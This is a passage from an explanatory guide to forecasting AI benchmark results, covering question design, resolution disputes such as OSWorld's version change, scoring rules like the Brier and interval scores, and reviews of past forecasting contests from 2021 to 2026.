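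The best AI systems are now about as good as professional forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. AI seems to be weaker on conditional questions, such as what the best bookkeeping score will be if OpenAI releases a new model by June. Astral Codex Ten reports that in November 2026 experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The contests also cover many subjects, so they are weak evidence of how well AI forecasts benchmark scores.

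An AI draft can bias people just as a displayed trend can. If everyone in a survey starts from the same draft, its mistakes will appear in most of the answers, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Organizers can avoid this by showing the draft only after people have entered their own numbers, or by counting the draft as one more answer.

### A two-minute version of a long question

A thorough question about the bookkeeping benchmark might read:

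> For the end of each quarter of 2027, draw a probability curve for the highest score that any model on sale to businesses in the firm's country has achieved on version 1 of the bookkeeping benchmark, as shown on the maintainers' results page. Version 1 has 200 tasks and allows one attempt per task, any scaffold and no web search. Explain your reasoning.

An answerer would have to find the past scores, check for faulty tasks, draw four curves and write an explanation. If the organizer looks up the records and checks the answer keys first, the question could become:

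> What will be the best score on the bookkeeping benchmark by a model on sale on 31 December 2027?
>
> **Records so far:** 17% (August 2025), 26% (March 2026), 40% (December 2026), from the maintainers' results page on 5 December 2026.
>
> **Estimated maximum:** 90%, because 20 of the 200 tasks have wrong answer keys.
>
> **Your answer:** There is a 10% chance that the score will be below …%. It is equally likely to be above or below …%. There is a 10% chance that it will be above …%.
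>
> The full rules and a chart are below. You can skip this question.

Two minutes should be enough for most people, though the organizer should time a few volunteers to make sure.

The short version leaves out the timing of the progress during 2027. It also leaves out the explanations, which can reveal problems with the question itself. Epoch AI could tell that some people had started from the old SWE-bench score only because they had written down their reasoning. An optional comment box would recover some of these explanations. When people don't look up the scores themselves, they are also less likely to notice that the organizer has missed one.

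Three numbers also leave out the shape of the curve. If somebody answers 50%, 62% and 78%, the chance of a score of at least 70%, the accounting firm's threshold, could be anything from 10% to 50%. A smooth curve through the three numbers gives roughly 25% to 30%. But a forecaster who expects either a modest improvement to about 60% or a breakthrough to about 75% could give the same three numbers while believing the chance is close to 50%. If the firm only needs to know the chance of reaching 70%, it should ask for that probability directly, which takes one number instead of three.

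## Deciding the outcome and scoring the forecast

After the deadline, someone has to decide what happened and then score the forecasts. Checking the source named in the resolution criteria should be enough to decide the outcome, but AI benchmark questions often require judgment too, because tests, testers and company policies change while a question is open.

### What changes before the deadline

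AI Digest collected forecasts until 20 January 2025 and settled the questions about a year later. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the risk ratings that four of the questions relied on, which left the one about persuasion without an answer. AI Digest could still settle the questions about cybersecurity and autonomy as yes, because OpenAI had already rated its Deep Research tool "medium" for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model "medium" for autonomy.

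The question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was harder to resolve because OpenAI had redefined that category. The median forecast was a 30% chance of a "high" rating. The question was eventually resolved as yes, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 seems to meet the old definition. That ruling makes the 30% forecast look poor. With the same model abilities, the forecast would have looked good if the question had been resolved as no, and would have been dropped from the record if it had been ruled ambiguous.

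For OSWorld, the test of computer use, Epoch AI first reported a final score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Computer science students had completed 72.4% of the tasks, so the correction moved the best AI from below their level to just above it. It also moved the score from the 60% to 70% range to the 70% to 80% range in Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, which paid out on the higher range.

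Epoch AI doesn't explain the correction, but several things could have produced different numbers. In July 2025 the maintainers changed most of OSWorld's instructions and grading programs and released the new version as OSWorld-Verified. Epoch AI found that they later changed another 10% of the instructions. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York next weekend, and its grading program relies on elements being at exact positions in TripAdvisor's pages, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible.

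Traders on Manifold disagreed about whether scores on the new version should count. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organizers, first replied that he would settle the question on the original version as best he could. If the maintainers couldn't give him a score, he would use his own estimate or cancel the question. Estimating would have been hard because no fixed number of points converts scores on one version into scores on the other. According to figures that one trader collected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26–28% on the original and about 36% on the new version, while an OpenAI agent scored 36% on the original and about 31% on the new one. By the end, traders were treating scores on the new version as valid.

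The new leaderboard also had more than one list. Its default view covers single models that work through the screen, while the full board includes systems that write code or try several approaches. The question allowed any AI system, but one trader had bet on the wrong outcome after reading it as a question about models. The top scores still differed in August, when Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed 90.2% on the full board and 86.0% for Claude Fable 5, the highest-ranked single model.

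When part of a result is missing, a judge can still calculate how much the missing part could change it. The final RE-Bench figure of 1.13, for example, left out two of the seven tasks. If the model had made no progress on those two, its average over all seven would be 0.81. If they were the two tasks with the highest estimated maximums and the model had reached both, the average would be 1.53. The median forecast of 1.1 could therefore have been too high or too low. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, only one task was missing, so the full result had to be between 80% and 82.5%.

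A question can have two answers even when it relies on an official statistic. AI Digest asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem "by December 31st 2025", but didn't specify which period the figure should cover. Epoch AI gives about 0.625%, an average over several months of Gallup polls, while Ajeya Cotra of METR gives 1% for December alone.

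Sometimes the source never publishes the data needed to settle a question. A human expert checked 100 of the AI-written questions from Bosse and colleagues and found three that needed cancelling because the data didn't exist. A US government shutdown had stopped one data series, and the sources for the other two had never published the required numbers. The AI judges running on Gemini 3 Pro would not have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Whoever settles a question should open the source and keep a dated copy.

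### The 2026 audit of the data behind AI forecasts

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public data that forecasters use, covering 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones from trends in training compute and test results, but concluded that the data couldn't support such forecasts without strong assumptions.

To learn how training compute affects METR's time horizon, a forecaster needs both numbers for the same system. Of the 62 systems, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a time horizon, but only seven had both. Companies that keep their models closed rarely disclose compute, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no estimate, including every closed one from 2026. None of the 35 downloadable systems had a time horizon. Because the gaps depend partly on whether a system is closed or downloadable,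 a trend through the seven complete cases may not apply to the rest.

The results also came from few sources. Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's time horizon work. If METR's tasks have a flaw, all 52 share it, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among 52 separate studies would be.

Revised tests were another problem. Seven models had time horizons from both versions of METR's task suite. One doubling in the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings in the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If one model's time horizon was 16 times another's in the old version, it would be about 28 times the other's in the new one. A judge who multiplied every old result by the same factor would wrongly keep that ratio at 16. Costa estimates that it would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions to reliably detect a distortion half as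 large.

Costa chose the systems for one analysis and warns that the percentages describe only this sample. METR's share is high partly because the analysis needed time horizons. Ho and colleagues built their capability index from 38 benchmarks, so forecasters of general ability have more sources to draw on. But any benchmark can change versions before a question about it is decided. Costa recommends that forecasters state the version, how they would link it to a new one, and the scaffold, budget and grader. These details would also give the judge most of the information needed to settle a dispute.

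### Asking a panel

When no source has the answer, the organizer can ask a panel of experts. Suppose somebody predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would play the board game Othello better than any human after learning only from games against itself. By 2020 the techniques existed, but nobody may have bothered to build the program. A panel can decide whether a competent team could have built it. It can also decide whether a score on a new benchmark is as impressive as the target score on an abandoned one, or whether a program used "hard-coded knowledge".

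When a panel decides the outcome, forecasters have to predict the panel's decision. This works only if the panel follows the facts so closely that studying them is the best way to predict what it will decide. The organizer should choose the members before the outcome is known and exclude anyone with a forecast at stake. The organizer should also collect votes before the members discuss the case, because otherwise the first confident speaker may determine the result.

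### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra published ten forecasts about tasks that AI might be able to do by 31 December. She gave five of them a probability of about 80% and five harder ones about 20%. For tasks that were too expensive to test, she would rely on the judgment of friends who understood current AI well. On 13 August she judged all ten early, with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives these verdicts:

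| Task | Forecast | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play a video game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph request | 80% | Not yet, but close |
| Make a simple story game with two hours of play | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
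| Play *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy card game, about as well as a top player | 20% | Not yet |
| Organize a wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Not yet |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet |
| Make a text game or story game as good as ones she admires | 20% | Not yet |
| Write a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish | 20% | Unclear |

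The Olympiad forecast was the easiest to judge. The contest has a fixed date and official marking, and several AI systems got the full 42 points, so nobody has to decide which problem was the hardest.

The Pokémon forecast took more interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one game in the series in May after months of play, and Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours, which Cotra considered close to a child's time. She thought computing effort was the fairest comparison, and estimated that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a leading model roughly 4 × 10¹¹ per token. On those figures, a child playing for 50 hours uses as much computation as a model processing 450 million tokens. The original forecast didn't specify a measure, so someone who judged Opus 4.7 by its months of play could have reached a different verdict in May.

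Cotra's forecast about a mathematics paper shows how a single forecast can combine two abilities that AI may not gain at the same time. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed them. When Cotra announced that her forecast had come true, several people objected that an AI could not explain its results well enough to write the paper. Her wording was "write a paper", so read literally, the forecast might not yet have come true. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she called the milestone "beaten in spirit" but ambiguous. She could have avoided the problem by making two forecasts, one about proving a publishable result and one about writing it up without help.

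Nobody had publicly shown an AI doing the whole birthday party task. Fable thought it had probably happened without being documented, Sol thought it probably hadn't happened, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's view. She added that an AI might manage it only with more setup and expense than a children's party is worth. Her January rules partly cover this, because they allow the AI to cost about as much as hiring a person to do the job, regardless of what parents would want to spend.

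There was no public example of an AI-organized wedding either, but Cotra was confident that this one hadn't happened, because companies would have a strong incentive to offer such a service and she would almost certainly have heard of the first one. A lack of reports is much better evidence when a success would have made news.

Four of the forecasts, two about videos and two about games, required the AI to work from a single paragraph. Fable at first counted the four-minute video as done, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. For the simple story game, the models cited games on sale that their makers advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that people had given the AI many more instructions to make these games, but thought an AI with a good scaffold could probably meet her conditions. Like the judgment about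 Othello, this is a judgment about what AI could do if somebody tried.

The wording of one forecast also differs between the two posts. In August, Cotra judged the card game against "a top player who's been playing for 50 hours", but the January version that the Effective Altruism Forum republished has no 50-hour limit. This didn't affect the outcome, because AI agents with a scaffold made specially for the first *Slay the Spire* or its sequel were still far below top players. The wording might matter in a closer case, so a judge should always use a dated copy of the original.

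Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But she had chosen them partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks also makes them easier for AI. The same bias probably affects most sets of forecasting questions, since organizers prefer questions they can settle.

### Scoring a probability

The most common scoring rule for yes/no questions is the Brier score:

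Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower scores are better. If the accounting firm's forecaster gives a 25% chance that a model will reach 70% on the bookkeeping benchmark, the score is 0.06 if none does and 0.56 if one does. Someone who always answers 50% always gets 0.25. (The original version of 1950 gives numbers twice as large, so a judge should check which one a source uses.)

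Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score has this property. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability q, the expected score is:

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The 0.21 comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second part is zero only if q is 0.7. If forecasts were scored by their distance from the outcome, without squaring, the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest when q is 1, so this rule would reward people for exaggerating.

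The Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second forecaster thought the event ten times less likely. The log score, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened, gives these forecasts 4.6 and 6.9. It suits questions about rare events, but a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

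Cotra's forecasts show how much a score can depend on the judge. If her August verdicts were final and "probably done" counted as done, seven of her ten forecasts would score 0.04 each. The other three concern the party, the video and the paper. If the party and the video counted as successes and the paper as a failure, her average across all ten would be an excellent 0.04. With the opposite verdicts it would be 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time.

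If a panel can't agree, it can give a probability instead of a verdict. Suppose it gives yes a 70% chance. The judge can calculate a forecast's score for each answer and weight the two scores by 70% and 30%. A forecast of 80% would score 0.04 if the answer were yes and 0.64 if it were no, so its weighted score would be 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22. Forecasters still do best under this method by reporting what they believe.

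### Scoring an interval

For a forecast such as "an 80% chance that the score will be between 60% and 95%", judges can use the interval score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how it works for forecasts of disease:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the result falls outside

Here α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each point outside costs 10. Lower scores are again better. The 2025 result on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and two possible intervals would have scored as follows:

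| 80% interval | Score if the result is 80.9 | Score if the result is 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 94 | 14 | 14 + 10 × 3 = 44 |
| 60 to 95 | 35 | 35 |

The narrow interval wins with the actual result, but it would have lost if the best model had done 4 points worse.

The factor 2/α makes the rule proper. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one point. This always adds 1 to the width, and it cuts the penalty by 10 if the result is above the new end. The change is worth making only if the chance of such a result is more than 10%. The best upper end is therefore the value the forecaster gives the result a 10% chance of exceeding. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

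The interval score ignores the median. Bracher and colleagues describe a weighted version that includes it. For a median and a single 80% interval, it is:

weighted score = (0.5 × error of the median + 0.1 × interval score) / 1.5

Suppose the bookkeeping forecast had a median of 62% and an interval from 50% to 78%, and the result is 66%. The median is off by 4 points and the interval score is 28, so the weighted score is (2 + 2.8)/1.5 = 3.2.

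Interval scores have the same unit as the result, so averaging them across questions can be misleading. If one time horizon is 80 hours when the forecast's upper end was 40, and another is 2 hours when the upper end was 1, both forecasts miss by one doubling. But if the judge averaged the scores in hours, the first miss would count 40 times as much as the second, so it makes more sense to score time horizons in doublings.

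Different scoring rules can also rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the number of hospital beds that patients will need, one centered on 60 with a wide spread and one centered on 80 with a narrower spread. If the real number is 190, the first forecast gets the better log score because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets the better weighted interval score because it was closer to 190, and a hospital that followed it would have prepared more beds. The organizer should choose the rule before the results are known, based on which errors would harm the user most.

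### How little one outcome tells

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% and another says 60%. If the event happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07. If it doesn't, the second's is better by 0.13. So on a single question like this, the less accurate forecaster will get the better score 30% of the time.

Over many such questions, the first forecaster gains an average of 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question. The gain on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.092, so the standard error of the average over n independent questions is 0.092/√n. The average gain of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is about 340. Even then, the measured gain would be below two standard errors about half of the time. With 100 questions, the forecaster who says 60% still has the better score about 12% of the time.

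Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It compared a forecaster who always knew the true probabilities with others whose answers contained random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question contests. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

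Contests with many entrants are even less reliable for finding the best forecaster. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated 300 contestants who each answered 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while the less accurate ones gave more varied answers, and a few of them scored higher by luck.

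When Aldous made every contestant in the model less accurate, the better forecasters did become more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. The model also assumes that contestants make independent mistakes, whereas real forecasters read the same news and often err in the same direction. Still, AI Digest's survey had 421 participants and only 11 questions, so winning it would be weak evidence of skill. Also, when a contest rewards only first place, giving honest probabilities is not always the best way to win.

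Benchmark questions are also far from independent, since one strong new model can raise many scores at once. If the errors on n questions all have a correlation of r with each other, the questions carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The real correlation between forecast errors is unknown, but if it were 0.7, five questions would provide as much information as 5/3.8, or about 1.3, independent questions. Adding more benchmarks from the same year would hardly help, because even a thousand would be equivalent to only about 1.4 independent questions. Questions from different years and about different subjects add more information than another coding test with the same deadline.

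Adding forecasters doesn't add outcomes either. On RE-Bench, 86.6% of 149 people's 80% intervals contained the result. This is weak evidence of good calibration because all 149 intervals were scored against the same result, and a somewhat higher or lower one could have fallen outside many of them.

### A judge's order of work

For the bookkeeping benchmark, the judge should decide the outcome and finalize the list of cancelled questions before calculating any scores. Otherwise, the judge may be tempted to cancel a question because the result was embarrassing. If the answer is 66%, the forecast above gets a weighted score of 3.2.

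That number means little without a baseline forecast to compare it with. The record rose from 26% to 40% in nine months, and if it kept gaining the same number of points per month, it would reach about 60% at the end of 2027. With an 80% interval from 45% to 75%, this baseline scores 4.0, so the forecaster did slightly better than a simple formula. If the baseline had scored 2, the forecaster's extra work would have made the forecast worse.

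Next, the judge checks the interval, then the median. A median that misses by 4 points is unremarkable if the interval extended 12 points below it and 16 above, but the same miss would be a serious error if the interval had been 61% to 63%. Over many questions, about eight in ten results should fall inside the 80% intervals. With ten independent questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance of seeing six or fewer inside, so one poor set of results doesn't prove overconfidence.

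If the result falls far outside the interval, either the forecast or the question may be at fault. To help show which, the judge can calculate the score under every defensible answer. For the survey's question about weapons, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the answer is yes and 0.09 if it is no, so the choice of definition affects the score more than most differences in skill do. The forecaster's written reasons can also help. For example, a forecaster might have predicted 68% on the bookkeeping benchmark because they expected a model on sale to have that ability. They may have been right about the model and wrong only about whether anyone would test it in time.

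Finally, the judge considers how much of the result could be luck. The forecaster beat the baseline by 0.8 on one question, which covered a single benchmark in a single year. If the record had been 60% instead of 66%, the baseline would have won, with a score of 2.0 against the forecaster's 2.5. Before paying for this forecaster instead of using the formula, the firm should compare the two on many questions with different subjects and deadlines.

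## How well past forecasts of AI benchmarks did

Several organizers have collected benchmark forecasts and compared them with the results. In the first large contest, in 2021, forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Forecasts for 2025 were much closer on most benchmarks, but it is unclear how much of that accuracy came from skill.

### The 2021 Hypermind contest

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group at Berkeley paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a site where forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

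One of the four was MATH, a set of high-school mathematics contest problems. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on Planned Obsolescence that computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on it. The best model in 2021 scored about 7%, and the benchmark's creators thought that larger models alone would not raise that score much. On MMLU, the exam covering 57 subjects, the best score was 44%.

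| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust version (recognizing images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' combined 90% intervals. On MATH, the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until June 2025, three years after one was actually achieved.

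Google published the record MATH score, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Until then the best score had been about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. The verdict on a one-year forecast can therefore depend heavily on a single publication, though the forecasters should still have allowed for a jump at any point in the year.

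Small prizes, about $20 per person for each question, may partly explain the forecasters' errors, as may Hypermind's software, which limited how wide some of their intervals could be. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026 using software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by then, and Minerva scored above 50% in 2022.

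Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he believed most of his colleagues expected less than he did. Few of them had written down numbers, so nobody can check whether he was right about them.

### Better forecasts for 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. He reports the results in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). Both were close to the middle of what he had expected. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had given a 41% chance of a lower score. The best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, at his 66th percentile.

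Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. The Hypermind forecasters did worst. Their median for MMLU was 72.5% when he published his own forecast, and the result was again far outside their range. He had pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

Steinhardt had also listed possible sources of progress on MATH, so readers can check his reasoning as well as his numbers. He thought better prompting, more training on mathematics and larger models could together easily add 14 points. The actual gain was about 19 points. He had identified most of the causes but forgot that larger models usually train on more data. He also forgot that a new model can be worse than an old one in some respects. For example, the record-setting model had trained on far less mathematical text than Minerva.

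The rules also affected this result. The 69.6% leaves out a method from the same researchers that added about 10 points, because they had trained it on data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the record would have been close to 80%, and Steinhardt's forecast would have looked too low.

By 2023, forecasts of MATH were no longer always too low. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a crowd median of 76.3% for that year, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was just below that range. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) shows a crowd median of 95% for the best score by the start of 2025. The result was 94.8%, but people could update their forecasts until the last day, so the close match is hardly evidence that anyone predicted the score years ahead.

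### The existential-risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and could then revise their numbers.

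Some of the questions were about AI benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
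| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the first three rows show the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, forecasters who were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

Some superforecasters had missed news that was already public. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just scored 50%. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage. Cotra and Piper suggest that expectations were also low because forecasters expected little spending on training. Both groups thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra expected one to cost over $1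 billion by 2025.

The tournament casts some doubt on the claim that AI researchers had learned from their mistakes. Its AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, about 15 points below the best score at the end of that year. In 2023, before the outcomes were known, Steinhardt concluded that these experts had done fairly well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on AI forecasting, still cites his results as a sign that machine-learning researchers improved by the second year. If the experts' forecasts are left out, the evidence of improvement is mostly Steinhardt's own two forecasts.

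The same participants were much too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these misses. For instance, experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed only 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters failed to beat either formula. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula. These averages cover questions on all subjects, including some about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change works very well for those questions, but it would have been far off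 on MATH.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents to its survey of 2025 forecasts mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter. They were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

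They answered in December 2024 and January 2025. The table shows the starting scores that AI Digest supplied, with updated scores in brackets where OpenAI's announcement of o3 on 20 December changed them.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
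| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench.

The FrontierMath result was partly luck. Among the respondents ranked on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before the o3 announcement and 275 afterward, according to the AI Futures Project. The early group's median was about 30% below the final score, and the later group's was about 10% above it. Epoch AI doesn't specify whether these are relative differences or percentage points. The overall median of 40% combined a group that was too low with one that was too high, and a different mix would have made it less accurate.

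A second coincidence is that FrontierMath's faulty problems made forecasts of 40% look accurate. On Epoch AI's later scale, which corrects for those problems, a score of 40.7% becomes about 71%, so respondents who expected models to solve 40% of the problems had underestimated the models. Epoch AI's own reviewer had thought 75% a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He later counted that as an error, but it was a better estimate of what the models could do than the survey's median.

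Respondents expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified because many developers tune their models for it and because scores often rise quickly in the middle of the S-curve. The best score did pass 90% in 2026, but a few months later than they expected.

About a third of respondents also gave valid 80% intervals. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The OSWorld figure may still be based on a score of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later corrected. The average is close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasters, but it is weak evidence of calibration because there were only five results, all from the same year and affected by the same new models.

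### Why respondents underestimated Cybench

A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Some wrote that the tasks were hard and that they expected slow progress, but did not extend the trend in past scores. Others expected developers not to publish high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also help criminals break into computers, and publishing the score would invite scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score, which resolved the forecasting question.

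Ignoring the trend can explain only a small part of the miss, though Epoch AI suggests it was one of the main causes. Pimpale and colleagues used past results to make their forecasts at about the same time, and even their high forecast for Cybench was only 66%.

The survey's starting score was also 10 points too low, at 35% instead of 45%. Its forecast of 62% was a gain of 1.1 in log-odds. The same gain from 45% gives a forecast of 71%, which would have missed by 11 points instead of 20. Correcting the starting score might therefore have helped more than using a better method.

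### Benchmarks and revenue

Respondents did much worse on revenue. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the outdated starting figure, but respondents also underestimated growth. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Only 58% of the 80% intervals for revenue contained the result.

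They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. On OpenAI's risk ratings, the median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

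Epoch AI thinks respondents may have done worse on real-world effects because they had less good data to extrapolate. But they also got revenue wrong, even though it had a clear numerical history. This suggests another problem, that knowing how capable models will be isn't enough to predict how much customers will pay for them.

Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had also been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too low on revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. She still came third in the survey.

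### Whether a simple trend would have done as well

The fairest test of the 2025 medians is whether they beat a mechanical forecast from the same data. The high forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues allow this comparison for two of the five benchmarks. For these forecasts, the researchers assumed the best published scaffolds, which is close to what AI Digest asked about.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Trend-based forecast | Result |
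|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |

The trend was slightly closer on both, and both forecasts missed in the same direction. So there is no sign that several hundred people knew anything beyond the trend on these two benchmarks.

The other three benchmarks don't allow a proper comparison. The only trend forecast for RE-Bench was for a much less generous setup than the one that produced the result. FrontierMath was less than two months old when respondents began answering, so it had no trend to extend. Pimpale and colleagues made no forecast for OSWorld. Respondents easily beat a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, but few people would have expected no change.

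Even where past scores exist, they may support several plausible trends. On RE-Bench, people who based their forecasts on earlier progress gave different answers, apparently because they had used different data.

### The expert panel in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. The institute surveys members of the public for comparison.

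In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview came out three days before the survey closed. It was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with nearly eight months left in the year.

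An out-of-date trend helps explain the low medians. If the 80% time horizon doubles every seven months, METR's original long-run rate, it grows from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year. That is exactly the experts' median, so their forecast looks like a reasonable extension of that trend. But METR had reported in January that time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, which would give 5.8 hours. Both rates come from 50% time horizons, so these calculations assume that 80% time horizons grow equally fast.

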